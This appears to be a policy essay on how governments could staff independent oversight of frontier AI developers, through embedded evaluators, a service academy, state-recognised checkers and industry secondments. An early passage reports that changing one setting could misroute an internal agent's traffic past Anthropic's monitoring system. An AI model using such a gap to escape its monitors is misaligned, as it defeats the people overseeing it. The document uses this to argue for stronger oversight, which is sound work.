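The engineers who reviewed a project for the French council had the designer's plans, but outside testers of AI have usually had only online access to a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument is still sound, because testing a finished model reveals little about what the company's own agents do while building the next one.

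*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation GovAI, gives an example of what an insider can find. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting could put an agent's traffic in the wrong category, where the system was much less likely to check it. METR thought hardly anyone could have guessed this without knowing the company's infrastructure.

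Later visits have shown how much outside investigators depend on what the company allows. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to read that they left a good deal of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

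In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the promise.

An assessor may also see evidence that it cannot publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company reasonably wanted to keep its rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which of them relied on redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement.

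AI evaluators do not have the access that state engineers had, although they are getting closer to it. A legal right like the European Commission's would make that access harder to withdraw. An employer with some authority would also help. The French council advised a minister who could refuse a project, whereas METR can only publish.

### What it costs when people leave

In a hypothetical example, a government spends £20 million training 100 recruits. If 20 per cent of those remaining leave at the end of each year, about 33 are left after five years (100 × 0.8⁵). If 5 per cent leave each year, about 77 are left (100 × 0.95⁵).

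| | 20% leave each year | 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years | 64 | 90 |
| Still employed after five years | 33 | 77 |
| Still employed after ten years | 11 | 60 |
| Total years of work in the first five years | 336 | 452 |
| Training cost per person still employed after five years | About £610,000 | About £260,000 |

When the leaving rate is high, the government pays more than twice as much for each person with five years' experience, but the total amount of work falls by only about a quarter. High turnover therefore does the most harm to work that needs experience, such as noticing that a company's explanation has changed since the last incident.

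If 20 per cent of a staff of 100 left each year, the government would have to train 20 replacements, at a cost of £4 million. If 5 per cent left, it would have to train five, at a cost of £1 million. The £3 million difference is £30,000 a year for each member of staff. If higher pay or more secure posts could cut the leaving rate from 20 to 5 per cent, they would save the government money as long as they cost less than that per person.

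A fast-moving field weakens this argument somewhat, because the state has to keep retraining the people who stay, while recruits from industry arrive with current skills. People who leave are not always a total loss either, since some return, as many of France's mining engineers do, and others may check AI systems for somebody else.

### A state school with a service obligation

In July 2020, the American commission on AI first proposed its Digital Service Academy as an independent federal entity (AIwire, 2020). The commission wanted the country to "grow tech talent with the same seriousness of purpose" that it brings to training officers, according to Federal News Network's *AI commission sees ‘extraordinary’ support to stand up tech-focused service academy*.

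Of the designs here, only a school adds to the number of experts. Without one, a new post in a ministry may just take an expert away from a university. A school could also choose its students before any company had hired them and teach them to think of the public as their employer. It might attract able people who cannot afford long study, as the French school did when it paid its students, unlike Prussia's unpaid traineeship.

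A school would be slow to produce graduates. If a parliament founded one in 2027 and it opened two years later with a four-year degree, the first graduates would start work in 2033. A shared education might also give them the same blind spots, with nobody from another school there to notice.

A government could avoid much of the delay by adding a short practical course to existing degrees, as France now does for its bridge, water and forest engineers. It could also borrow from Perronet, who had his advanced students teach the others and kept everyone busy with real work. That method suits a field whose textbooks are always out of date, but it would work only if companies or state laboratories gave the students something real to examine. Scholarships at many universities would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but they would also weaken the students' common outlook.

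An obligation to serve might do little to keep recruits after it ended. Suppose 5 per cent left each year during a five-year obligation, and half of the rest left as soon as it ended. About 39 of the original 100 would remain, compared with 33 if there were no obligation and recruits left at the higher rate. The state would still have gained more than 100 extra years of work. The academy's graduates would have owed five years of service, but a 2021 Senate bill, the *AI Scholarship-for-Service Act*, required service only for as long as the scholarship had lasted, according to FedScoop's *Senate bill looks to boost AI talent in government*.

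Graduates would also need a job that makes use of long experience. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes one modelled on the work of bank supervisors. Supervisors would gather information from the developers and have wide discretion to act on it, instead of only enforcing a fixed set of rules. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that each supervisor should follow one company for a long time and learn how it works. It argues that inspections at fixed intervals cannot keep up with a complex, fast-changing industry.

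GovAI considers the objections that supervisors might add to the regulatory burden, neglect the worst risks, leak what they learn, or use their discretion arbitrarily. It finds none of them decisive, because governments have long supervised banks this way and supervisors can adapt as the technology changes. Another difficulty is that supervisors who stay with one company get to know it well but may also come to share its views. France makes its engineers change posts before each promotion. A similar rule for AI supervisors would break up such attachments, but it would also waste much of what they had learned about the company.

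### Checkers whom the state recognises

Germany sets much stricter examinations for the people who check structural calculations than for those who make them. The same approach could work for AI with far fewer people than a corps, and it could start sooner because several organisations already do this kind of checking.

Illinois has gone part of the way with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer hires the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence". Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish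 an outline of the findings within 30 days.

That September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for further safeguards in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares both with Bavaria's rules for structural checking engineers.

| | Bavarian checking engineer | Illinois auditor | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|
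| Who chooses the checker | The building authority | The developer | The company, which should use several organisations |
| Proof of competence | Ten years' work and the judgement of a state committee | "Demonstrated competence" | Deep expertise in the relevant risk |
| Independence | No part in the project and no related commercial interests | No financial interest in the developer | No company ownership, other major business or payment that depends on the findings |
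| What the public learns | Usually nothing directly | An outline | Methods, findings and terms of access |

The Illinois auditor is in some ways closer to the French technical controller, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor just as the owner chooses and pays the controller. A developer could therefore look for a lenient auditor. A legislature could follow Bavaria and prevent this by having the authority appoint the checker and by setting a fixed scale of fees, so that checkers can't compete on price.

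Deciding what the checker should check against is harder. A German engineer compares a design with published standards, but AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Bavaria's ten-year requirement would also exclude almost everyone, because companies have been building models of this kind for less than ten years.

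Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to evaluate AI systems despite the missing standard. The developer states why it believes its system is safe, and the evaluators try to confirm or disprove each claim. This can be done now, but a developer that claims little can pass easily. The Illinois law has the same weakness because its audits test whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains. A state office could gradually correct this if it collected the findings from every company and turned them into common rules, much as Baden-Württemberg's office for structural engineering collected experience from building accidents.

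Some checks don't need an elaborate standard. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. A checker could read a random sample of 300 of the others. If 1 per cent of the unreviewed records were serious, the sample would miss them all only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 100,000 is still 1,000 cases a week, so a checker worried about rare disasters would need a larger sample or a better way to pick the records.

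Checkers also have to be acceptable to politicians. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. State recognition could answer part of this complaint, because anyone who met published requirements could become a checker, whatever their connections. It would not help if the committee that recognised checkers had the same ties.

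Charnock and colleagues point to another drawback of voluntary evaluation. A company that lets evaluators in may have to publish embarrassing findings or hand records to a court, and it can avoid both by refusing. The researchers still recommend that companies start at once, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A law that applied to every large developer would remove the advantage of refusing. But Charnock and colleagues also note that few organisations are qualified to do the work, so a legal requirement could create demand faster than competent checkers can meet it. The design would then still depend on a school to train them.

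### Secondments from industry

Borrowing people from companies is the quickest way to get current knowledge, and someone else has already paid for their training, so the £20 million in the retention example would almost disappear. Mahmood proposes a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, so that engineers could help the government without interrupting their careers. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, by the American advocacy group ARI, suggests a pool of experts from companies and universities who already have security clearance and whom the government could call up at short notice in a crisis. Clearing them in advance would remove one of the longest delays in government hiring.

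A person on secondment still works for the company that sent them. Someone from OpenAI who assessed an OpenAI model would be judging their colleagues' work, and if they assessed an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be showing its methods to a competitor. German checking engineers also review their rivals' designs, but the calculations for an office block are worth much less to a rival than the training methods for a leading model.

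Financial regulators use waiting periods to control such conflicts. Charnock and colleagues cite an American rule that makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they have examined. A similar rule would suit permanent staff or independent evaluators, but it cannot work for secondees, who are expected to go straight back to their company. The government can only limit what secondees see. They could build tests, teach permanent staff and help in emergencies that did not involve their employer, while officials did the judging. ARI's plan fits this division of work because it combines the reserve with a permanent career track for AI specialists in each of the armed services.

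Secondments could also go from government to industry, as in the French armaments corps, which lends its engineers to companies and expects them back. A government could send recruits to work at an AI developer for a year or two, then bar them from assessing that company for a while. This would provide the practical training that a state school lacks, though the pay might tempt recruits to stay. Companies would worry about their secrets, but the precautions that Charnock and colleagues suggest for visiting evaluators, such as company-owned computers, logged access and separate workspaces, would also suit trainees.
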